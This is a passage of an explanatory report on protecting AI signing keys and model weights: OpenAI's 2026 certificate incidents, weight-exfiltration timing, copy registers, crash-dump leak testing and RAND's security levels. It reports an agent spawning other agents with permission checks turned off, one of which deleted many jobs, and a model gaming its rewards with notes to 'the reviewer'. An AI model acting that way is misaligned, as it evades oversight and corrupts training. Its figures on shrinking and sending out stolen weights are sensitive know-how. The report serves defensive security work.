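On 31 March 2026, malicious code ran in a workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps. North Korean hackers had tampered with Axios, a popular library for sending web requests, and the workflow downloaded the compromised version. The workflow had access to the certificate and other credentials for signing ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and the Atlas browser. Anyone who stole them could have passed off malware as an OpenAI app.

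OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on 10 April, concluded that the malicious code had probably not taken the certificate, based on when the code ran, when the certificate entered the job, and the order of the job's steps. It attributed the incident to the workflow, which had requested a component by a label that could be redirected to new code, as in the tj-actions attack, instead of by the fixed identifier of one version. The workflow also had no minimum waiting period before installing newly published packages.

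OpenAI nevertheless treated the certificate as compromised. It released new versions of its apps signed with a new certificate and planned to revoke the old one on 8 May, 38 days after the exposure. In the meantime it relied on notarization, a check in which Apple scans an app and records its approval. By default, macOS blocks a downloaded app that lacks this approval. OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new approvals under the old certificate, so macOS would have blocked a thief's new app unless the user overrode the warning.

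OpenAI waited because revocation could also block new downloads and first launches of its genuine older apps. It wanted to give users time to update and said it would revoke sooner if it saw any misuse.

After OpenAI revoked an old certificate, macOS warned some users who hadn't updated ChatGPT that it contained malware and moved it to the trash, as heise's *Alleged malware* reports. Revoking the certificate on the first day could have done this to many more users. OSXDaily's *Mac Saying ChatGPT is Malware?* said the warning was almost certainly a false alarm. That was good advice in this case, but people who get used to false alarms may ignore a real one.

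OpenAI's best evidence is the notarization records. OpenAI reviewed every approval under the old certificate and found nothing unexpected, so apparently no thief got an app approved before the block began. The records can't show whether someone had copied the certificate, because they don't include apps signed without seeking Apple's approval. For 38 days, a thief could have tried to persuade users to override the warning. OpenAI didn't say which day the block began.

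On balance, the delay was reasonable because the theft was unlikely, the block already prevented most of the harm, and revoking at once would have broken working software. This reasoning depends heavily on the block. An access-token key usually has no second check like Apple's, so waiting 38 days to revoke one would leave users' accounts open.

OpenAI had to replace the certificates again a month later, after malware from the TanStack attack infected two employees' computers and stole credentials from source-code repositories they could access. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), these repositories contained signing certificates for its Mac, iPhone and Windows apps, and the incident also affected its Android signing keys. OpenAI had been tightening its defences since April, but the two computers didn't yet have the new settings. It found no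 misuse, blocked new notarizations again and scheduled revocation for 12 June, 30 days after the announcement.

The same delay is harder to defend the second time. In April, OpenAI had reason to think nothing had been stolen, but in May the malware had definitely taken some credentials from the repositories that held the certificates. OpenAI didn't say whether these included the signing keys. The second incident also shows that rotating a key does little if the replacement is just as easy to reach. If the keys had been in an HSM behind a signing service, the repositories would have contained at most a credential for requesting signatures, which OpenAI could have cancelled without affecting anyone's apps.

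### How quickly to revoke

Other companies acted much faster in 2026, mostly because they had stronger evidence of a compromise.

| Case | Evidence of a compromise | What else limited misuse | Time until revocation or blocking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eMudhra's weak keys | A researcher had signed a message with all eight | Some browsers require public logging of certificates, which exposes misuse | Chrome: 1 hour 40 minutes after the report; Firefox: under 3 hours |
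| DigiCert's certificates | Criminals had signed malware | Little | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| OpenAI, April | None found; theft judged unlikely | Apple's notarization | 38 days after the exposure |
| OpenAI, May | Malware had stolen credentials from the same repositories | Apple's notarization, on Macs | 30 days after the announcement |

DigiCert revoked 60 certificates. It had linked 27 of them to the intruders and couldn't confirm that customers still controlled the rest. Revoking certificates without proof of theft is sensible when it causes little disruption, because a company that waits for proof may never get it.

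Companies also have to revoke every certificate for the exposed key. Each of eMudhra's eight weak keys had a second certificate, signed by another CA. The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026) explains that Chrome blocked the public keys, which covered both certificates for each key. Blocking individual certificates would have missed any that weren't on the blocklist.

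Leaving an exposed key in service is the worst choice. In a case reported in October 2026, nobody had revoked a leaked master key for LiteLLM, software that connects applications to language models. Attackers found the key and used it to steal GitHub tokens, then took over a release process and published a package that stole credentials and installed a backdoor, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

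## Limiting, tracking and expiring copies of model weights

A company can revoke a stolen signing key but not stolen model weights. It can only make the weights slow to steal, keep fewer copies, and encrypt those copies so that it can later destroy the decryption keys.

### How long it takes to send 2 TB

Weights are much larger than keys, but this helps the company only if data leaves its network slowly. A thief inside the network could send out the example model's 2 TB in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a server. The transfer would take 44 hours at 100 megabits per second and 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

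The thief can shorten these times by sending less.

| What the thief sends | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 megabits | At 1 megabit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the weights, at 2 bytes each | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| The same, compressed without loss | About 1.4 TB | 18 minutes | 31 hours | 127 days |
| All the weights, rounded to 4 bits each | 500 GB | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 46 days |
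| A quarter of the 4-bit weights | 125 GB | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |
| A smaller model of 30 billion parameters, at 4 bits each | 15 GB | 12 seconds | 20 minutes | 33 hours |

Lossless compression shrinks bfloat16 weights by less than a third. A compressor can usually store the eight exponent bits of each weight in about three, but the other eight bits don't shrink, so a 16-bit weight still takes about 11 bits.

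Rounding the weights reduces their size far more. RAND warned in 2024 that 4-bit versions of models perform decently, so a company should assume that a thief will take only 4 bits of each weight. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, a much larger model than the example, at roughly that precision. A model trained with low precision in mind probably loses less quality than one a thief rounds afterwards, but the thief may accept a slightly worse model.

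A thief might also need only part of a model. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many separate sub-networks and only a few of them process each token. RAND thought that stealing perhaps a quarter of such a model could be enough for dangerous capabilities, but doubted that 1% would be of much use. These were cautious guesses, not experimental results. RAND advised treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. The example model would then count as at most 200 GB, which would take about 19 days to transfer at 1 megabit per second.

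None of this applies to a thief with physical access, because a drive that holds 2 TB fits in a pocket.

### Anthropic's limits on outbound traffic

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the computers that hold its weights. Its report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the limits as preliminary and experimental and gives no figure for them. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed. It already found the work useful, because its engineers had to learn what data was leaving, and why, before they could restrict it.

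In February 2026, Anthropic said that the limits made stealing several terabytes slower and easier to detect. It also described controls that stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its perimeter. Without such controls, a thief could copy the weights to their own account with the same cloud provider, and the traffic might look like a routine checkpoint save.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company began a wider security effort in April 2026 and that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. The block stops traffic to any unapproved destination, so a thief has to send the weights over an approved connection, where a limit on transfer speed would still slow the theft.

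Outsiders can't tell how well the limits work. In August 2026, Anthropic listed them among ten controls against weight theft but redacted its caveats on six without saying which, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's summary on ai.rud.is.

### Why experts disagree about the limits

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful for preventing theft and barely disrupt legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate work without stopping theft.

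People may disagree partly because they have different machines in mind. A training cluster sends out little besides measurements and logs, as long as its checkpoints go to storage inside the same perimeter, so the company can set a very low output limit there. A cluster that answers users has to send out much more text. At its fourth security level, RAND suggests limiting total output to perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, or about 3 KB a second. At around 4 bytes per token, the whole cluster could produce only about 800 tokens a second, while a single busy machine with eight GPUs can produce thousands. For clusters that answer users, the company therefore has to rely more on checking what leaves. RAND recommends an alert when a model's output contains large amounts of data that isn't readable text.

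A speed limit also only delays a thief, which doesn't help if nobody detects the intrusion. In 2019, hackers tampered with SolarWinds software updates to get into its customers' networks. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's 2024 study, says in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the hackers had about 14 months of undetected access. In that time, even a 1-megabit-per-second connection can carry about 4.6 TB, more than twice the size of the example model. An AI company therefore needs to cap total outgoing data as well as speed. One of RAND's suggestions, a cap of less than 1% of the weights' size per year, would let out at most 20 GB a year, so a thief would need at least 25 years to remove the 4-bit copy.

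### A register of approved copies

Limits on one cluster do not protect a copy kept elsewhere. RAND points out that a company with otherwise comprehensive security can still lose its weights through an additional, less protected copy.

The company should keep a register of every approved copy, with its location, purpose, owner, encryption key and deletion date. The checkpoint software can add an entry each time it saves. A program can compare the register each day with the files in storage and the results of the scans for weights. If it finds weights without an entry, someone has made a stray copy. An entry without a file also needs an explanation, because someone may have moved the file instead of deleting it.

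At its second security level, RAND lets researchers make untracked copies of weights, as long as the company either blocks copies that break its storage rules or regularly searches for them. At the third, the company keeps weights in a few centrally managed places, such as one each for training, research and production, and employees can't freely make more copies. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve a full copy for a new data centre. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices, and encrypting them in storage and in transit. RAND designed its 2026 controls for level three so that a company could introduce them within six to 12 months.

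The system writes crash dumps automatically, without these approvals. The register should therefore list any dump that could contain weights as a copy, with a deletion date like the others.

The register is likely to grow. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects theft to become harder to stop as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. It also expects thieves to become more interested in the weights as it closes off easier ways to misuse its models.

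Some companies also plant fake weights, which no legitimate job should ever open, and set an alarm on them. Anthropic (2026) lists such decoys among the safeguards it planned in October 2024. Many of RAND's experts thought decoys were ineffective. In a debugging environment, though, a fake checkpoint takes almost no resources to set up, and it could catch an intruder or an employee browsing where they shouldn't.

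### Using weights without reading them

Researchers have to run models constantly, but this seldom requires copying the weights. At level three, RAND recommends that even authorised staff have access to the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

The most restrictive software offers only a few operations, none of which returns a weight. To use a model, a researcher sends text and receives text. To adjust it, the researcher needs two more operations. One takes numerical inputs and returns the output of the model's last layer, and the other takes gradients for that layer and returns gradients for the inputs.

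Reviewers of such software have to consider what happens when someone uses it millions of times. Even if a function returns only one weight per call, a program could copy the whole model by calling it once for each weight. A function that reports the result of a researcher's own formula for the training error has the same flaw, because the formula could be "the value of weight number 1".

Debugging often needs more freedom than this. Popular software for debugging, and for studying how models work internally, gives its users full access to the weights, according to RAND. A company can still let engineers run any code on a machine that holds the weights if it strictly limits how much data can leave the machine, and RAND gives 400 KB an hour as an example. That limit would have been enough for Meta's engineers when they traced a fault to 32 damaged parameters out of 2 trillion, because the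 positions and values of those parameters take up less than 1 KB.

RAND also suggests giving each researcher a quota of 1 GB of output a month and capping the number of accounts at, say, 50. One researcher would need almost 42 years to remove the example's 500 GB copy, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months. Elsewhere, RAND allows up to 100 people this kind of access, which would cut the time to five months. Individual quotas are therefore too generous without a lower cap on the combined output of all accounts.

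RAND proposes an isolated room for work that cannot be done over a limited connection. The room's computers have no network connection and no working ports, and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out. Engineers there can open full GPU dumps with any debugger. But the room is expensive, few people can use it at once, and hidden devices may become harder to find as electronics get smaller.

### Encrypting weights while a processor uses them

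Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but a processor has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing shields them from the rest of the machine even then. It typically works like this:

1. The company stores the weights in encrypted form.
2. A serving machine starts a program in a protected area of memory, and the processor signs a statement identifying the program's code.
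3. A key service compares the statement with a list of approved programs, and sends the decryption key only if it matches.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and sends out only the model's answers.

RAND recommends a stricter version in which the protected area generates the key and never releases it. Its experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing would be a major improvement. But in mid-2024, RAND considered confidential computing on GPUs too new for production, and GPUs had no protection against an attacker who could physically tamper with the machine. Microsoft has since adopted confidential computing for signing access tokens, a much smaller task whose code rarely needs to change. Training would be harder to protect, because researchers change the code all the time and someone would have to approve each version.

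Confidential computing doesn't necessarily keep weights out of crash dumps. If an administrator of the host machine dumps a protected virtual machine's memory, the file contains encrypted data, but a dump written by the operating system inside the virtual machine is readable because that system can read the decrypted memory. The company still has to turn off or encrypt those internal dumps.

### How few people should have access

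RAND's experts also disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number is very small, such as the low tens. Others called such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Rodriguez and Harris record Nevo's argument for giving few people access to the weights. If 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% sure of each one, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people that well.

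The result depends heavily on the 98%, which is only an illustration. If the company could be 99.9% sure of each person, the chance of a leak would be 5%, but nobody can reliably tell an employee who merits 98% confidence from one who merits 99.9%. The calculation also assumes any one of the 50 could take the weights alone. If the theft required two people, there would be a 26% chance that the group included at least two dishonest people, and they would still have to find each other.

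Under Anthropic's rule, as the company described it in 2025, an employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission ends automatically after a limited time. The company has since reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. But it says its current security standard doesn't cover "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Until a revision in May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

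Counting employees also misses AI agents. ai.rud.is describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover these agents, so the company learned of them from the deletion. When Anthropic reduced standing access, it counted automated accounts as well as human ones, and other companies should do the same.

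The company can resolve much of the dispute by distinguishing between people who can use the weights and people who can copy them. Hundreds of researchers can safely use the weights through software that never returns any of them. RAND would allow only 20 people to make copies, which seems feasible because a company rarely needs a new full copy.

### Why a new model doesn't disable a stolen one

Companies often replace their models, but retraining a model or changing its weights does not affect a copy that has already been stolen. The thief can keep running the old copy because it needs no outside service. Retiring a signing key is more effective, because services can then reject tokens signed with it.

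In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key for several of its models, including Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is, they had access to that model for about two weeks, and Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors never had the weights. Anthropic could not have cut off their use of the model if they had.

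Stolen weights lose some commercial value as better models appear. Nevo argues that this offers little reassurance if the model can help someone do serious harm, because it remains just as capable of that after the company has replaced it.

### Giving each checkpoint its own key

A company can use cryptographic erasure to make encrypted copies of its weights expire. It encrypts each checkpoint with a separate key, normally 32 bytes long, and destroys that key when it retires the checkpoint.

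Suppose the company saves a 14 TB checkpoint on 1 March and encrypts it before writing it to disk. That night, a backup system copies the encrypted files. On 3 March, a training process loads its part of the checkpoint, crashes and leaves a crash dump. A researcher decrypts the weights for an evaluation and keeps the decrypted copy on another server. On 1 June, the company destroys the key.

| Copy | What it contains | After 1 June |
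| --- | --- | --- |
| Main storage | The encrypted checkpoint | Unreadable |
| Backup | The same encrypted files | Unreadable, even if nobody deletes it |
| A copy of the backup that a thief took in April | The same encrypted files | Unreadable, unless the thief also has the key |
| Crash dump | Up to 28 GB of decrypted checkpoint data | Still readable |
| Evaluation copy | 2 TB of decrypted weights | Still readable |

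The thief's copy of the backup is the closest thing to a revocable copy of the weights. The company still has to find and delete the crash dump and the evaluation copy.

The dump could also undo the erasure of the other copies. If the training process did its own decryption, the dump may contain the checkpoint's key, and a thief with both the dump and the backup could then read all 14 TB. The company should treat this key like a signing key and do the decryption in a separate program with dumps turned off.

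Erasure also fails if another copy of the key survives. Companies usually encrypt each checkpoint key with a master key in an HSM and store the encrypted key next to the checkpoint. If the company deletes the encrypted key but a backup still has it, anyone who can use the master key can recover the checkpoint. It is safer to give each checkpoint its own master key in the HSM and destroy that key and any backups of it. Key services often impose a waiting period before they destroy a key, in case the request was a mistake. The register should list the checkpoint as readable until that period ends. Afterwards, someone should try to recover the checkpoint from the backup and confirm that they can't.

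### Which old checkpoints to keep

Researchers have good reasons to keep old checkpoints. Anthropic reports that in February 2026 it noticed Mythos Preview learning to game its rewards during training. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, and adding caveats to score better on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned to do this, and changed the training tasks. If it had kept only the latest checkpoint, it would have had to restart that stage of training or try to train the behaviour out.

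Older checkpoints also help engineers find when a numerical fault began, and let researchers repeat an earlier result or study how an ability developed. Nobody knows which checkpoint they will need, so the easiest policy is to keep them all.

For the example company, that would mean a great deal of data. If it saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days, it will have 2,160 of them, or about 30,000 TB. It can keep far fewer and still be able to go back:

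- every hourly checkpoint from the last two days (48);
- one a day for the 12 days before that (12);
- one a week for the rest of the run (11).

That comes to 71 checkpoints and about 1,000 TB. A team in Anthropic's position could still go back three days. If it noticed a problem only after three weeks, it would have to restart from a weekly checkpoint and might repeat up to an extra week of training. On 1,024 GPUs this is expensive, so a company that has often found problems late should keep daily checkpoints for longer.

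When the run ends, the company can reduce each weekly checkpoint to its 2-byte weights, which take up 2 TB. Researchers can still study these reduced checkpoints, but can't use them to resume training exactly where it stopped. The company could erase each one after six months unless somebody gives a reason to keep it.

The risk from an old checkpoint depends on how late in training the company saved it. A checkpoint from the first week may be almost useless to a thief, while one from the last week is nearly as capable as the finished model and may be more dangerous if the company hadn't yet trained it to refuse harmful requests. The company should protect late checkpoints at least as well as the model it releases. Because a thief needs only one checkpoint, keeping 71 in one well-guarded place is safer than keeping five on researchers' servers.

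### When someone finds a stray copy

Suppose a scan finds 500 GB of weights in a shared debugging folder, with no entry in the register. As with a log that contains a secret, the company should save the evidence before it deletes anything. It should:

1. Block all access to the folder, and save its access records and file details somewhere else.
2. Identify the model and version, how much of it is there, and whether the files are encrypted.
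3. Find out who made the copy, when and why, and whether the same person or program made others.
4. List every account that could have read it since then, and every download, with the number of bytes.
5. Delete the copy along with its old versions, snapshots and backups, and check that the deletion worked.
6. Replace any credentials that were in the folder, and fix whatever allowed someone to make the copy.

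What happens next depends mainly on the access records.

| What the records show | What the company can conclude | What it should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete records and no unexplained reads | Theft is unlikely | Treat it as a near miss and correct the cause |
| Missing records, or an account that intruders may have used | Someone may have stolen the weights | Investigate as a suspected theft, and search outbound traffic for the whole period |
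| A large transfer to an unknown destination | Someone has probably stolen the weights | Tell the authorities, and plan for misuse without safeguards |

In the second case, the company can compare the size of the copy with the traffic that left. If the outbound limit was 1 megabit per second and the folder had existed for three days, at most about 32 GB, or 6% of the copy, could have gone out by that route. A speed limit is useful even if it never stopped a thief, because it limits how much could have been lost. This limit doesn't cover copies that left on a drive.

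RAND expects companies to report severe breaches, including suspected ones, to law enforcement and others with a stake, even at its second security level. In a June 2026 proposal for regulation, Anthropic (2026) included the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights among "critical safety incidents". After a confirmed theft, the most useful thing the company can provide is a frank account of what the model can do without its safeguards, so that others can prepare.

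If the thief publishes the weights, the company can do very little. Both leaks that RAND cites ended with the weights being published. In February 2023, Meta announced a model called LLaMA and offered its weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them online as a torrent, a download in which each user passes pieces of the files to others. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't remove those on people's own computers. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or 130 GB at 2 bytes each, so anyone with a 100-megabit connection could download it in about three hours.

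In January 2024, a compressed version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it, and said the copy was watermarked. A watermark can help a company work out whose copy leaked, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the model.

In both cases, the developer had already let the weights leave its control, so limits on its own network would not have helped. To be able to end a customer's access, a company has to let the customer use the model without handing over readable weights.

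## Testing the protections and judging a company's claims

A company may forbid crash dumps on every machine that handles a signing key, but a machine set up in a hurry may still write them. The company can find such machines by planting harmless data in a program, crashing the program on purpose and searching for copies of the data.

### Planting data that is safe to lose

The planted data, or marker, should look like real data but give access to nothing. For secrets, the testers generate a new random token for each test, in the same format as the company's real ones, and an RSA key that no service accepts. For weights, they fill 2 GB of memory, one GPU's shard in the running example, with random numbers distributed like real weights. A program generates these numbers from a seed, a short starting value that always gives the same sequence. The testers keep only the seed and recreate the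 numbers when they need to compare them with something they have found.

Each location needs a different marker so that testers who find one in a log can tell whether it came from an environment variable, the startup settings, the signing program's protected memory or a checkpoint buffer.

The list of markers should stay on one machine that the search doesn't cover, and the search program shouldn't print the markers it finds, or the next search will find those copies too.

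Fragments of a secret count too, because half of one prime is enough to rebuild an RSA key. The testers can search for any 16 consecutive bytes of a planted secret. An accidental match is practically impossible, even in the 30,000 TB of checkpoints that the example company could accumulate. The testers also have to look for the encoded and compressed forms of the secret that ordinary scanners often miss.

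### Crashing the program on purpose

The testers should check the search before they check the protections. They turn off the protections on a machine with no network connection, crash the program and search the dump for the markers. If the search misses any, they fix it before continuing. They should also put a marked file in every place the search should cover, such as the log store and the backups, because a search program that lacks permission to open a folder may report it as clean.

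The test then has five steps:

1. Choose a machine at random and leave its settings as they are.
2. Start the signing or training program with the markers in memory, and let it sign a file or begin saving a checkpoint.
3. Crash it, using a different fault each time, such as a full disk, an illegal GPU memory access, or a hang after which someone requests a dump.
4. Ask an engineer who doesn't know about the markers to diagnose the fault in the usual way.
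5. Search for the markers after an hour, after a day, and once the last copy should have expired.

The engineer is part of the test because people make many of the copies, for example by attaching a log to a fault report or downloading a dump to a laptop.

Crashing a live training job would leave 1,024 GPUs idle. The testers can avoid most of that idle time by using planned restarts. Once the job has saved its last checkpoint, they crash one process instead of stopping it cleanly. ByteDance had about 9,000 planned restarts in three months. But if the protections fail, the dump will contain real weights as well as markers, so the first tests should use spare machines and random weights.

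| When | Where to search | What a marker there would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After an hour | The machine's disk, shared memory and swap space; the job's folder; staging caches; local logs | The program or the operating system wrote it to a file |
| After a day | Central logs, the debugging environment, fault reports, experiment trackers, backups | A collector, a backup system or a person copied it |
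| After the full retention period | All of these again, with old versions and snapshots | Deletion failed, or someone made a copy outside the schedule |

If dumps last seven days, old versions another 30 and backups another 90, the testers would run the final search on day 128. If the protections worked, there will be nothing to delete, so the testers also need to put a marked file in the dump folder on the first day to test the deletion.

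### What counts as a pass

The signing program passes only if the search finds no part of any marker outside the program's own memory. A 16-byte fragment in a file that only administrators can read still counts as a failure.

The training process also has to keep every planted secret out of its files, but its weights may appear in registered checkpoint storage. If engineers have turned on GPU dumps with all five skip options, a dump may also contain the GPU's registers. Any larger block of marked weights is a failure.

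On day 128, the testers should be unable to recover the file in the dump folder, but they should still find the record of who opened it and how many bytes that person transferred.

The engineer also has to be able to find the fault. If the remaining data isn't enough, the company should treat that as a failed test, because engineers who can't do their work will eventually turn the protections off. If the testers find a marker that the company's own scanner missed, the company has to fix both the leak and the scanner.

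### How much 60 clean tests prove

Suppose the company runs 60 independent tests and finds no leaks. If each crash leaks with probability p, the chance of 60 clean results is (1 − p)^60. At a leak rate of 5%, that is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tests therefore rule out leak rates above 4.9%, but not lower ones.

| Independent tests | Leaks found | Highest leak rate the tests don't rule out |
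| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

When there are no leaks, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

If each interruption had a 5% chance of leaking something, a leak would be likely over a 90-day run. Salpekar and colleagues reported 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for Meta's 32,000-GPU job. At that rate, the example's 128 servers would have about 26 interruptions in 90 days, and the chance of at least one leak would be 74%.

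The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If one network fault crashes all 1,024 training processes, that counts as one test, however many dumps the testers search. If they crash six types of machine ten times each, and every machine of a type has the same settings, the 60 results may give little more evidence than six tests, and six clean tests don't rule out a leak rate of 39%.

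If a setting is meant to turn crash dumps off completely, crashing one machine of each type will usually show whether it works. Faults that depend on timing, like the race condition at Microsoft, are much harder to find. If a fault appears in one crash in 1,000, a test of 60 crashes would miss it 94% of the time.

The result is also weaker if the search misses some leaks. If it finds half of them, 60 clean tests rule out only leak rates above about 10%.

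Automation is the practical way to run large numbers of tests. A company that crashes ten spare machines a night will have run 3,000 tests after ten months. But if it upgrades CUDA in the ninth month, most of those tests were on software it no longer uses. It should repeat a smaller set after every such change.

Regular tests also catch protections that fail silently. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not apply its filters for dangerous biology requests to any traffic from its human-feedback vendors, whose workers help train its models. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. About 133 million exchanges went unfiltered. A later review of the saved transcripts found no worrying misuse. Sending one test request a week that the filters should have blocked would have revealed the problem within days.

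### Five measurements worth tracking

Between tests, a few numbers are enough to show whether the protections are getting worse.

| Measurement | How to get it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age of the oldest signing key that any service accepts | Collect the list of accepted public keys from each service | The signing team's records show when it stopped using a key, while some services may still accept it |
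| Number of unregistered weight copies | Compare scans of storage with the register | It falls if the scans cover less storage |
| Age of the oldest dump past its deletion date | List dumps, old versions and backups | It misses laptops and vendors |
| Longest time from finding a leaked secret until every service rejects it | Time real cases, and rehearse with a test key | An average would hide the slowest service |
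| Share of machine types with a clean crash test in the last 90 days | Keep a record of each test | Testers may repeat the easiest crash |

The most useful measure is the age of the oldest accepted key. The example company signs with each key for 90 days and accepts it for another seven, so this age should never exceed 97 days. In 2023, it would have been about seven years for Microsoft's consumer keys. The age is easy to collect, and an automatic alert can go to someone with the authority to retire the key.

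The number of unregistered weight copies should be zero, but a report of zero means little unless the company also states what share of its storage it scanned. Coverage can vary widely within one company. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use checked all of one kind of traffic and 0.2% of another, according to ai.rud.is. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of one risk all happened in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%.

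### RAND's five security levels

Customers and governments can't test a company's protections by crashing its machines, so they usually have to rely on published standards and ratings. The best-known scale, from a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines each level by the attackers that a company's protections should stop.

| Level | Attackers the protections should stop |
| --- | --- |
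| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state might have more than an 80% chance. RAND offered its security levels as guidelines and said they should not be part of a compliance regime, so a company can call itself "level three" without anyone having checked.

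RAND's August 2026 proposal makes level three easier to check. The proposal's 262 controls, which RAND adapted from NIST's general catalogue of security controls (SP 800-53), address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND's summary of the proposal doesn't single out logs or crash dumps.

In NIST's catalogue, control CM-12 requires an organisation to document where it stores and processes important information, and SI-11 requires error messages that help people fix a fault without revealing anything an attacker could exploit. NIST wrote these controls for computer systems in general, so an assessor has to recognise that a folder of GPU dumps is a place where the company stores weights. An assessor who thinks only of checkpoint storage could mark CM-12 as complete and miss the folder.

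Standards are weak even for checkpoints, which are much better known. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* calls a checkpoint a portable copy of the model and finds that existing standards don't sufficiently cover the systems that save them. RAND's list of controls includes encrypting model weights and letting only authorised staff reach them. A company could do both for its checkpoint storage and still have decrypted weights in a crash dump.

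### A draft standard for level five

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, published a first draft of a standard for level five, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion. It is meant to let AI companies reach level five by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

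The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chips, and leaves the rest to existing high-security standards. This is probably why it doesn't mention an inventory of weight copies or crash dumps, which a company can turn off in an afternoon.

Several of its requirements would nevertheless affect debugging data:

- **Memory isolation:** AI processors have to stop the rest of the machine from reading sensitive memory, even if an attacker controls that machine. Data has to be encrypted again before the machine can reach it. A CPU dump of a staged checkpoint would then contain only encrypted data, and so would a GPU dump saved to the machine's disk.
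- **Approved software only:** Machines with direct access to the weights may run only tested and signed code. The draft bans interactive coding there, which would seem to rule out much ordinary debugging too.
- **Limits on outbound data:** Hardware has to cap the speed at which data leaves these machines, so a stray dump inside the boundary would be slow to steal.
- **Exfiltration tests:** The company has to test whether data can get out. The draft leaves the frequency to the company. A marked block of weights would suit this test well.

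Current hardware doesn't fully meet the memory requirement. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the CPU for their isolation, whereas the draft calls for the AI processor alone to control it. Under the draft, companies should also test a sample of processors before accepting them, to confirm that the isolation works.

### Who checks the company's answer

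A written framework describes what a company intends to do. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, published an example framework for a hypothetical developer. The example draws mainly on the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and leaves some sections as placeholders for companies to complete. Two companies could adopt nearly the same text and get very different results in a crash test.

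Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a regime works less well if any of its main parts is weak, including the checks on whether companies comply. They then compared four options for AI:

| Option | How someone would check | Expected security |
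| --- | --- | --- |
| Standards enforced by the government | Audits, inspections in person, government penetration tests, protection for whistleblowers | High |
| Approval for sale to the federal government | Outside audits, regular scans for flaws, incident reports | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Outside audits, regular scans for flaws, incident reports | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No formal checks; companies may choose government testing | Low |

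The strictest option would also cost companies the most and could slow innovation. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend a single option for every case, because the choice depends on how dangerous frontier AI turns out to be.

For debugging data, an inspection is worth much more than a questionnaire. An inspector could bring markers, choose the machines on the day and watch the search. The company shouldn't choose the machines, because it would naturally pick ones it knows are in good order. Outsiders with enough access do find weaknesses. According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

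### How OpenAI and Anthropic stand

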